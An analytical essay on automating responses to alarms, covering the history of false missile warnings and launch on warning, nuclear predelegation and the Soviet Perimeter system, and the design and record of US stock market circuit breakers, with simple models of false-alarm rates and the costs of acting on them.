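Critics of launch on warning sometimes cite 20,784 false indications of missile attack on the United States between 1977 and 1984. *Let's go No-LOW* attributes the number to a 1986 issue of *The Defense Monitor*, from the Center for Defense Information, and adds that more than 5% of the indications needed a second look. Marsh reproduces NORAD's counts up to 1983, which indicate what the total includes.

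| Level of response | Conferences, 1977–83 |
|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 17,796 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat | 999 |
| Threat assessment conference, with more senior officers | 6 |
| Missile attack conference, with the president | 0 |

The first row falls 2,988 short of 20,784, about what one more year would add. The possible threats equal 5.6% of the routine conferences, which also fits the description. So the well-known figure almost certainly counts routine conferences. Hart and Goldwater explain that staff held these conferences for events other than threatening or ambiguous launches, such as natural heat sources or sensor adjustments. Describing them all as false indications of attack greatly exaggerates the danger.

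The count of six also has problems. In one of the six, on 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union had actually launched four missiles as part of troop training, and the sensors gave an unusual projection of where one might land. The count leaves out the 6 June alarm because nobody called a threat assessment conference, even though bomber crews started their engines. Another of the six, on 3 October 1979, began when a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

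The system produced about 2,500 events a year at one level, 143 at another and one at a third. Whoever writes a trigger decides which of these events will set off a response.

### How likely an alarm is to be genuine

Marsh used a rate of one false alarm a year. Suppose that a real attack happens once in a thousand years on average and always sets off the alarm. In a thousand years there would then be about 1,000 false alarms and one genuine one, so any given alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being genuine. If *a* is the yearly rate of attacks and *f* the yearly rate of false alarms, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

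*p* = *a* / (*a* + *f*)

Adding a second sensor can greatly increase the average time between false triggers. Suppose each of two sensors gives one false alarm a year, independently of the other, and the trigger requires both alarms within ten minutes. A false alarm from the first sensor then sets off the trigger only if the second gives one in the ten minutes before or after it. That window is 20 minutes out of the 525,600 in a year, so the two coincide by chance about once in 26,000 years.

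| Trigger | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors within ten minutes | 0.000038 | 96% |
| The same, but 1% of false alarms affect both sensors | 0.01 | 9% |

The last row shows how much depends on the sensors being independent. Marsh made a similar calculation with a combined rate of one false alarm a year, and found that two false alarms would overlap for long enough to allow a mistaken launch less than once in 19,000 years. She concluded that an accidental launch would probably never happen if the United States required two types of sensor. She stated that she was assuming independence, but her conclusion fails if a single fault can produce both alarms.

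The faults of 1979 and 1980 were roughly of this kind. The simulated attack and the faulty chip both affected information after it left the sensors, so one error could put any combination of missiles on the displays of several command posts at once. Agreement between the displays was weak evidence of an attack, because NORAD supplied the data for all of them. Staff found the mistakes by going back to the sensors.

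Engineers cannot determine by testing how often a fault will affect both sensors. For an alarm to be more likely genuine than not, fewer than about one false alarm in a thousand must affect both. To be 95% confident of that rate, engineers would need to observe some 3,000 false alarms with none affecting both sensors, which would take 3,000 years at one a year. They can look for parts the sensors share and separate them, but they may not know about every connection.

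The attack rate also changes with events. If a crisis raises it to the equivalent of one attack in ten years, the chance that a single-sensor alarm is genuine rises to 9%, and the figure in the last row of the table rises to 91%. People are therefore right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis. But a crisis may also cause more false alarms, because staff expect the worst and both sides move forces.

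### When an automatic response is worth it

A probability alone does not say whether to respond. Let *B* be the net benefit of a timely response to a real threat, compared with no response, and *C* the net cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile on average only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

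If a false response does as much harm as a timely one does good, the threat must be more likely than not to be real. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the probability must exceed 99%. Since *p* depends on the two rates, the rule is equivalent to *aB* > *fC*, which means that the expected yearly benefit must exceed the expected yearly harm. An approver who dislikes probabilities may find this version easier to check.

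The rule explains why Strategic Air Command could sensibly start its bombers' engines on an alarm that was almost certainly false. Suppose starting them is a loss of one unit and saving the bombers from a real attack is a benefit of 10,000. Starting the engines is then justified if the probability of a real attack is above about 0.01%, and even a single-sensor alarm, at 0.1%, meets that threshold. But fuel may be the smallest part of the loss. In 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. One official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

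Missiles are different because nobody can recall them. Even with two independent sensors, the rule allows a launch only if a mistaken launch is less than about 26 times as bad as a timely launch is good. If 1% of false alarms affect both sensors, a mistaken launch has to be less than a tenth as bad. It's hard to see how starting a nuclear war by mistake could meet either condition when submarines could still retaliate later.

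### What a check gains and what it costs

The rule so far compares responding with doing nothing. An operator usually has a third choice, which is to have someone check the alarm first. A check stops some false responses, but it may also use up the response window or wrongly stop a response to a real attack. Write *s* for the share of real attacks that still get a timely response after the check, and *r* for the share of false alarms that get past it. The automatic response is better than the check only if

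(1 − *s*)*aB* > (1 − *r*)*fC*

The left side is the benefit the check loses in real attacks, and the right side is the harm it prevents in false alarms. If checking always takes too long but catches every false alarm, *s* and *r* are both zero and the formula reduces to the earlier rule. If the check rarely causes a response to fail, automation is much harder to justify.

In the grid example, suppose the twenty-substation trigger goes off five times a century, once because of a real attack and four times falsely, so *p* is 20%. Splitting the network in time saves $200 million on average in a real attack, and a false split costs $10 million. The rule requires *p* to be above 4.8%, so an automatic split is better than none.

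Alarms can be checked in two ways, illustrated here with invented figures. The duty manager can decide whether to act, which adds 25 minutes, as calculated earlier for a plan kept in a drawer. This allows a timely response to 40% of real attacks and lets through 10% of false alarms. Alternatively, an operator already in the control room can spend two minutes comparing the alarms with power meters on a separate network. This allows a timely response to 90% of real attacks and lets through 30% of false alarms.

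| Policy | Net benefit per century | The same if a false split costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Split automatically | $160 million | −$200 million |
| Two-minute check | $168 million | $60 million |
| Duty manager decides | $76 million | $40 million |

The last column might describe a network where the split would cut off a hospital with no working generator. The benefit of stopping a real attack stays about the same, because an uncontrolled blackout would reach the hospital anyway. The automatic split is worse than doing nothing in this case, but both checks are still worthwhile. With the cheaper false split, the short check beats full automation by only $8 million, so slightly different assumptions could reverse their order. But the slow check performs badly in both columns, and an operator who compares only full automation with the duty manager would miss the best policy.

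The separate network matters more than the number of substations. If forty sensors each gave one false alarm a year, independently, twenty would practically never do so in the same minute. Almost any false alarm that reaches the threshold will therefore have a common cause, such as a bad software update. Raising the threshold to twenty-five would do little to prevent false alarms from a fault that affects all forty. Meters that measure something else and run different software would help, for the same reason that NORAD wants radar as well as satellites.

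An attacker can also create a common cause deliberately. Two retired generals, James Cartwright of the United States and Vladimir Dvorkin of Russia, warned that cyberattacks on warning systems could produce false alarms. An intruder who wanted the network split could send twenty false reports to trigger the playbook, which would then split it. The false alarm rate would depend on what the intruder chose to do, so past records would be of little use in predicting it.

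Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of determining whether an attack was under way from the job of responding to it. A grid company could do the same by having one team judge whether the trigger has been met and another carry out the response, so that people eager to respond don't also decide whether the evidence is good enough. The assessors also need permission to take their time, because punishing delay makes assessments faster but probably worse. In two American false alarms, warning staff took eight minutes to sort out confusing data and lost their posts for it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

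### The dispute over the posture

Missiles in silos are vulnerable because an enemy knows where they are. Supporters of launch on warning argue that an enemy gains less by attacking these missiles if the president can fire them before they are hit. Harold Brown, later Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that this possibility made an attack on the silos risky and unattractive, and the physicist Richard Garwin also thought launch on warning could strengthen deterrence.

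Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) give the fullest defence of prompt launch in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested. They argue that it could limit an enemy's remaining forces, restore deterrence after a first nuclear strike, or let the United States use its weapons before the enemy destroys them or cuts off the president. They accept that haste raises the risk of a mistake. Their remedies include better warning, forces that can survive an attack, exercises for senior advisers and a crisis handbook prepared in advance. The handbook would set out how to gather information and develop options, but would leave the order to the president.

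Many of the strongest critics of launch on warning worked in the government or the military. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under President Kennedy, reportedly told a general that the country would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, said the practice would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. In 2012, Cartwright, who had commanded US nuclear forces, led a report that proposed extending decision time from minutes to between 24 and 72 hours. George W. Bush as a candidate and Barack Obama as president both expressed concern about the posture, but neither changed it.

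Outside government, the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the United States could take its silo missiles off alert without waiting for Russia, because its submarines at sea can survive an attack and retaliate. In the firing rule, this argument is about *B*, because launching the silo missiles early adds little if the submarines can retaliate anyway. Defenders reply that some targets are urgent and that an attack might cut the president's links to the forces. Ford proposed protecting those links and improving missile defences, so that leaders could wait out an attack.

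The firing rule leaves out deterrence. By the time an alarm sounds, deterrence has either worked or failed, and *B* and *C* cover only what happens next. But the possibility of a quick launch may have made an attack less likely beforehand. Ford therefore distinguishes having the option to launch on warning from having a policy of doing so. President Reagan's 1981 directive on nuclear planning made the same distinction. It said the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners unsure of how it might respond.

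A playbook with an automatic executor loses that distinction. A president can keep the option of launching on warning for its deterrent effect and still decide not to use it when a warning comes, but a machine will carry out the response whenever the trigger is met. This is tolerable for the grid as long as the operator would want the split every time, but it makes a threat that its owner hopes never to carry out a poor candidate for automation.

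Several governments have since promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law the next month stated that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. None of these commitments sets a minimum time for the decision. A president with two or three minutes could do little to check a mistaken assessment, whether it came from staff or software.

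## Authority given in advance: nuclear predelegation

A president who has only two or three minutes still makes the decision, but an attack might first kill the president or cut communications with the forces, leaving nobody able to give the order. President Eisenhower addressed this risk in the 1950s through predelegation, giving subordinates authority in advance to act under stated conditions without a fresh order. His instructions resemble a playbook in most respects, since officials spent years drafting them and he edited and approved the text. The main difference is that a senior officer would carry them out and could decide not to act.

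### How Eisenhower's instructions were made

Eisenhower started with air defence, where an approaching bomber would leave little time to telephone anyone. He gave the authority to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft in April 1956, and revised procedures for using it followed that December.

Wider authority took longer. The State Department's Policy Planning Staff produced a draft in January 1957, according to a National Security Archive document list. The State and Defense departments apparently wrote the next draft together in February (Wellerstein 2020, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*). In May, two State Department officials advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept delegation to Strategic Air Command in case a nuclear attack cut off the president (Smith and Bowie 1957, *Use of Nuclear Weapons*). Eisenhower approved a general authorization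 a week later. State and Defense then spent about two years turning it into detailed instructions, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared versions for individual commanders in late 1959.

Eisenhower followed the drafting closely. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting at which Eisenhower said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a rapid response might need more delegation. Dulles feared that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of the weapons or try to expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The National Security Archive reports that in December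 Eisenhower was also concerned that commanders should not pass the authority down, for example to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

In November 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy defense secretary, to tighten wording that might seem to give commanders licence to use the weapons. He wanted to approve any supplementary guidance himself, and he asked Gates to meet the commanders so that they would all understand the text the same way. By Burr's account, Eisenhower was very confident that his commanders would not overstep their instructions. His edits instead guarded against a loose phrase allowing one of them to act on a mistake.

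### Conditions, limits and gaps in the text

*Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (Bundy, 1964), a later memo to President Johnson from his national security adviser, describes the conditions most clearly. It covers updated instructions that Johnson had approved that March and understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

| Situation | Must the commander try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
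|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States has occurred | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort consistent with preserving the command | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

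The conditions are loosest where the response would do least harm to civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was much less serious if they would hit only military forces. A playbook's author could apply the same principle by requiring more evidence for more destructive responses.

Commanders also could not use nuclear weapons in response to minor incidents. They could respond with them to an attack on American forces abroad only if it was clearly meant to make a major force "militarily ineffective" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2001). The February 1957 draft limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the president. But the instructions made no general distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. Burr points out that if Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops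 in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the US commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allows retaliation only if a nuclear attack has occurred, as authenticated by procedures the president has approved, and the commander cannot communicate with the Joint Chiefs. It tells commanders to make sure they don't assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lasts only until the commander can reach the president or another "person empowered to act in his stead".

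The Atlantic commander's version treats one of the two conditions, lost communication, as evidence of the other, an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* requires the commander to prepare every possible means of communication in advance and try them all. Only after establishing that communication is impossible may he "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". Eisenhower had insisted that a commander should know for a fact that the attack had happened. Lost communication is weak evidence of an attack if all the links fail by accident far more often than anyone attacks. The memorandum reduces the danger a little by requiring the commander to warn bomber crews that he may recall them before they reach their targets.

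Much of the text is still secret, so the authentication procedure may have required more than this. The government withheld in full three of the nine pages of the Strategic Air Command memorandum, six of the eleven pages of the Atlantic one, and four pages of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*. It released more of the general instructions in 2001, but Burr reports that the Defense Department apparently resisted full release because some passages related to current war plans.

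### Daniel Ellsberg's account of the Pacific

The main account of how the authority worked in the field comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, he describes joining a study of nuclear command and control for Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific. The study group visited every command post in the region in 1959 and 1960.

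Ellsberg said that Felt had delegated his authority to the Seventh Fleet and various other commanders, who had delegated it further, for use if they lost contact with their superiors. In an interview excerpted in *U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia and China* (2017), he recalled that communications failed for part of every day and that the delegations did not change when communications later improved.

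On this account, ordinary radio trouble routinely met one of the conditions, although the drafters had treated lost communications as a sign of an emergency. Radio trouble alone didn't authorize the use of any weapons, because there also had to be an attack. But if Felt's links were down for two hours a day, and a major attack began at a random moment, there would be a one in twelve chance that he was already out of touch, even if the enemy had not cut any lines.

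*Minor officers ’had N-attack authority’* reports a news conference during Jimmy Carter's presidency at which Ellsberg described a major at Kunsan in South Korea who had twelve aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. The major felt he could order them to attack targets in Russia and China. If Ellsberg remembered this correctly, it shows what the major believed, but not what anyone had authorized him to do. The belief is still alarming, since he would presumably have acted on it.

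The evidence for these claims is weaker than for the presidential instructions. Ellsberg said he had seen written authorization, but he lost his copies of the nuclear documents. His brother had buried them in a rubbish dump, and a storm destroyed the marker, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Daniel Ellsberg’s Doomsday Machine* (2018). He rebuilt the story from notes and memory, as WhoWhatWhy's *Daniel Ellsberg on Nuclear War* explains. Documents establish that presidents delegated authority to top commanders and that Eisenhower worried about it being passed further down. Papers from 1968 also set out who would take over a top commander's "personal authority" if he was unavailable. Felt's wider delegation and the daily failures rest on the recollection of Ellsberg, who was well placed to observe both.

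### The orders that Kennedy and Johnson inherited

Kennedy inherited the instructions in January 1961. Within days, Bundy, also his national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) also describes a meeting in January 1963 at which Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He thought only the president should decide to launch in response to an apparent attack. Fourteen months later, he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

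It was not even clear who counted as the president. According to notes from a March 1964 briefing, if commanders could reach neither the president nor the vice-president, the power was "in McNamara's hands". There was no vice-president at the time, and by law the Speaker of the House of Representatives came next. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) suggests that Johnson's advisers were thinking of the military chain of command instead of the constitutional succession. A commander trying to reach a person "empowered to act" might therefore have called the wrong person.

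In September 1964, the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater spoke publicly about predelegation, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson didn't correct the record. The secrecy also limited expert review, because even experts who wrote top-secret studies on the weakness of American command systems could not freely discuss the advance authorizations.

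In October 1968, Johnson's advisers found a serious fault in the standing orders. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, the orders called for a nearly automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. The proposed new orders allowed commanders to make a limited response against the country responsible and told them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser, told Johnson that the change was essential and that the existing arrangement "was dangerous". The Joint Chiefs agreed. Johnson approved the change the next day.

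These orders are hard to reconcile with Bundy's 1964 summary, which mentioned strategic retaliation only against the Soviet Union and did not permit attacks on its territory in reply to an assault on forces overseas. The orders may have relied on a separate, less selective war plan. Burr asks which plan required a nuclear response to a conventional attack, but the answer isn't in the released papers. Three presidents had approved or kept the orders by the time their advisers called the orders dangerous. The released text contains no expiry date, which would at least have forced each president to review the instructions.

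### Perimeter

The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its leaders with a system called Perimeter, which went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives a careful recent account of how it fitted into the chain of command:

1. In peacetime, the forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order.
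2. If leaders suspect an attack, they can issue a preliminary command. This opens the channels for a launch order and gives a reserve command post conditional authority to issue one.
3. Before using this authority, the reserve post has to confirm that nuclear explosions have occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone.
4. If it issues the order, special missiles carry radio transmitters over the country and send the command directly to individual silos.

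US intelligence tracked a test of the last step on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993) reports in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a communications rocket, which relayed it in flight to a missile based in Kazakhstan. The missile then flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

Sources disagree about what happens at the reserve post. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and wrote that a small team had to carry out certain mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. The research institute RAND also describes the "Dead Hand", a common name for Perimeter, as an automated system. Podvig writes that the system never operated automatically and that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. But he adds that nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew had.

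Soviet witnesses also disagree about whether their country deployed an automatic nuclear trigger. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed one using seismic, light and radiation sensors, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on a trusted general's advice and it was never built. Another general said that the military had explored such systems and stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Yet *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) points out that several interviewees said the Soviet Union did deploy an automatic trigger, to be activated only in a crisis.

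The best written evidence is a Central Committee document from 1985, published in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). In it, the official Oleg Belyakov complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system that leaders would activate in a crisis. His complaint strongly suggests that the country didn't yet have one. One could have been deployed later, but the document fits Surikov's and Podvig's accounts better than the claim that the system was fully automatic from the start.

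Belyakov also wanted the Soviet Union to notify its adversary. An automatic threat can deter only an enemy who knows or suspects that it exists. For the same reason, Eisenhower's instructions could have added little to deterrence while they stayed secret.

The preliminary command could be useful in an ordinary playbook, because it keeps the mechanism inactive until people have reason to expect trouble. Suppose the conditions for a response arise falsely once a year on average, and leaders activate the mechanism for 14 days every ten years. A false response then happens about once in 260 years. If tension makes false conditions ten times as common during those 14 days, it happens about once in 26 years. A grid operator who activated the automatic split only after a warning would get similar protection against false alarms, but the mechanism would do nothing against a surprise attack. People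 may also activate it too readily. Podvig notes that the threshold for the preliminary command is not prohibitively high, because it isn't itself a launch order.

### Permission to act and automatic action

Blair called American predelegation the United States' own version of the doomsday machine, with less gadgetry and more people authorized to launch. Both had similar conditions for launch, including lost communications and signs of nuclear explosions. But when those conditions were met, an American commander had permission to act and could still wait ten minutes or decide that something was wrong. An automatic executor responds whenever its conditions are met. A crew that only carries out mechanical steps falls between the two, since its members have no authority to judge the situation but could still refuse to act.

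A commander's judgment is most useful when an order's conditions are met but the people who wrote it would not want the response. For example, a single missile might have been launched by accident. In 1967, a commander could have declined to attack China over something the Soviet Union had done, while a machine would have followed the old orders until somebody changed them. Soviet leaders kept a similar freedom for themselves. Podvig writes that they might not have retaliated against a single launch or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

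This protection has a weakness, because predelegated authority passes to commanders when they have lost contact with everyone who might know more than they do. McNamara worried in 1963 about their judgment in these conditions. A commander can also stretch the order, for example by treating a border clash as a major assault. A machine that works properly doesn't do this, so automation removes one cause of wrongful use, but it also removes a defence against false alarms.

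The political scientist Peter Feaver described the underlying difficulty in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) as the "always/never" problem. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never be used otherwise. Many measures that help with one requirement make the other harder to meet. Delegation is a good example. Suppose that each of *n* commanders has a probability *g* of surviving a real attack and responding to it, and a probability *w* of using the weapons wrongly in a given year. If they act independently, the probability that at least one responds is

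1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ

and the probability of at least one wrongful use in a year is

1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ

The table uses invented values of 70% for *g* and 0.1% for *w*.

| Who holds the authority | At least one response to a real attack | Wrongful use in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | 70% | 0.1% |
| Three commanders | 97.3% | 0.3% |
| Seven commanders | 99.98% | 0.7% |
| Fifty officers | Practically 100% | 4.9% |
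| Two commanders who must both agree | 49% | 0.0001% |

Going from one commander to seven almost guarantees a response. Increasing the number to fifty barely raises the chance of a response further, but makes wrongful use seven times as likely. On these figures, Eisenhower's six or seven readers were about the right number, and delegation on the scale Ellsberg described added far more risk than benefit. However, the calculation makes all the larger groups look better than they were, because one attack could kill several commanders and one false report could mislead them all. Each commander also controlled only some of the forces, so a response from the Pacific wouldn't have replaced one from Strategic Air Command.

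An automatic executor can also fail to act if the attack destroys it or its sensors. If it survives, it does not hesitate or refuse, so it may come closer to "always" than a person would. Whether it comes close to "never" depends almost entirely on the conditions set for it to act and on the absence of faults. Soviet designers reportedly wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No test could confirm a probability that low, and it would not cover an authorized response to a false alarm.

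Human judgment can add only a short delay. In the grid example, an automatic split takes six minutes, and waiting for the duty manager adds 25. If the company instead gives the authority to the control-room operator who makes the two-minute check, the total is eight minutes. A machine then needs to act alone only in attacks with a response window between six and eight minutes.

The operator has to be awake, trained and able to see evidence that the trigger leaves out. The company also has to accept that some operators will wrongly decline to act. If it punishes them for that, the next operator will probably split the network whenever the trigger is met, and the two-minute delay for the operator's check will serve no purpose.

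## Automatic pauses: the case of market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a published rule that automatically halts trading on a stock exchange when prices move by a set amount, without even a two-minute check by an operator. The United States adopted one for its whole stock market in 1988 and has rewritten it several times since. It works much like a playbook entry with an automatic executor, except that the response is only a pause.

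### How the American rule works

The rule compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its value at the previous day's close.

| Level | Fall in the index | Halt if reached before 3:25 p.m. | Halt if reached later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 15 minutes | None |
| 2 | 13% | 15 minutes | None |
| 3 | 20% | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

If the index closes at 5,000 on Monday, a fall to 4,650 on Tuesday stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall to 4,350 stops it for another 15, and a fall to 4,000 ends trading for the day. Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. A halt covers all shares and share options on US exchanges.

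According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a Level 1 halt takes five steps:

1. Before trading starts, a central data processor calculates the day's thresholds from the previous close.
2. From 9:30 a.m., it receives a new value of the index every second and compares it with the thresholds.
3. When the index has fallen 7%, it sends a message to the exchanges and other subscribers.
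4. The exchange that lists each share sends out a halt message for it.
5. After 15 minutes, the listing exchange restarts trading with an auction of the waiting orders. Other exchanges in effect wait for it to do so.

In March 2020, CME, the Chicago exchange where S&P 500 futures trade, did not receive the automatic messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Across the four halts, traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts before CME stopped trading. Since October 2020, CME has reopened these futures five minutes before the stock market reopens, so that their prices can guide the share auctions.

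Individual shares have a separate rule. In the version modeled in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a simulation study of AI trading programs, a share's price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

### Revisions since the 1987 crash

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady observed that disorder had interrupted trading anyway, and it preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". Kodres explains in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that the commission partly blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy whose users sold more futures as prices fell, though later studies questioned its influence. The commission wanted trading in shares and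 futures to stop together, because traders shut out of one market would move to the other. It hoped that a pause would keep prices from overshooting, but did not expect it to change their direction.

| Year | Thresholds | Length of halts | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow down 250 or 400 points (then 12% and 19%) | 1 or 2 hours | The 1987 crash |
| 1996 | Unchanged | 30 or 60 minutes | Faster trading technology |
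| January 1997 | Dow down 350 or 550 points (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 or 60 minutes | Old thresholds had become small percentages |
| April 1998 | Dow down 10%, 20% or 30% | Up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day | The 1997 halt |
| 2012 | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | The 2010 flash crash |

The thresholds were set in points, so they went out of date as the market rose. On 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points, only 4.54% of the Dow, stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. After the market reopened at 3:06, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, found that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945. The industry concluded that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of early closure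 may have added to the selling.

The next thresholds were too high to halt trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow was down 9.2% at its worst, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020), short of the 10% needed for a Level 1 halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rule allowed no such halt after 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began at 2:32. Some shares traded at a penny. At about 2:45, a separate mechanism paused S&P 500 futures for five seconds, and the Dow rebounded within minutes. The timing suggests that a very short pause can help, though one case doesn't prove it.

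The exchanges then moved the cut-off to 3:25 p.m., lowered the thresholds and introduced limits for individual shares. The National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) reports that Nasdaq and NYSE Arca planned to start overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on 6 December 2026, with temporary limits that generally stop a share from moving more than about 20% from its evening reference prices. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) reports that the SEC had conditionally approved overnight trading on five exchanges, and that existing night venues handled about 0.9% of share volume. The market-wide rule, as the Working Group described it in 2021, starts measuring only at 9:30 a.m.

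### The four halts of March 2020

The 2012 version halted trading for the first time as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date (2020) | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the mechanism worked as intended and that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon became steadier. The opening and reopening auctions together handled about the same volume as ordinary opening auctions in January.

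The SEC had asked the exchanges and FINRA, which regulates brokers, for the study, so the exchanges were judging their own rule. Their advisers came from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu. The data show that the halt mechanism worked, but are weaker evidence that the halts calmed traders. Three of the four halts came in the first six minutes of trading, and on 16 March most shares in the index had not opened when trading stopped. The Working Group itself notes that the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day, so prices might have settled without a halt.

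*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses records of individual trades and quotes and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group, so that trends common to both cancel out. It finds that the halts made share prices more volatile immediately after reopening and widened the gap between buying and selling prices. They also increased trading volume and encouraged purchases of the hardest-hit shares. The paper concludes that the halts helped stabilize the market despite making conditions worse at first. This result depends on the comparison group, which is hard to choose because the rule stops every US share at once.

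The World Federation of Exchanges' *Circuit breakers and market quality* (2022) is more favourable to circuit breakers. It compares returns, volatility, trading costs and the balance of orders before and after the halts, for companies just inside and just outside the S&P 500. The federation's announcement, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, reports that returns stabilized, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Investment Executive adds that the gap between buying and selling prices widened after the halts, which agrees with the difference-in-differences study. The two groups of companies behaved alike, but trading stopped in both, so comparing them tests only whether index membership mattered. The federation is the exchanges' trade group, and it presented the paper with panellists from Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange.

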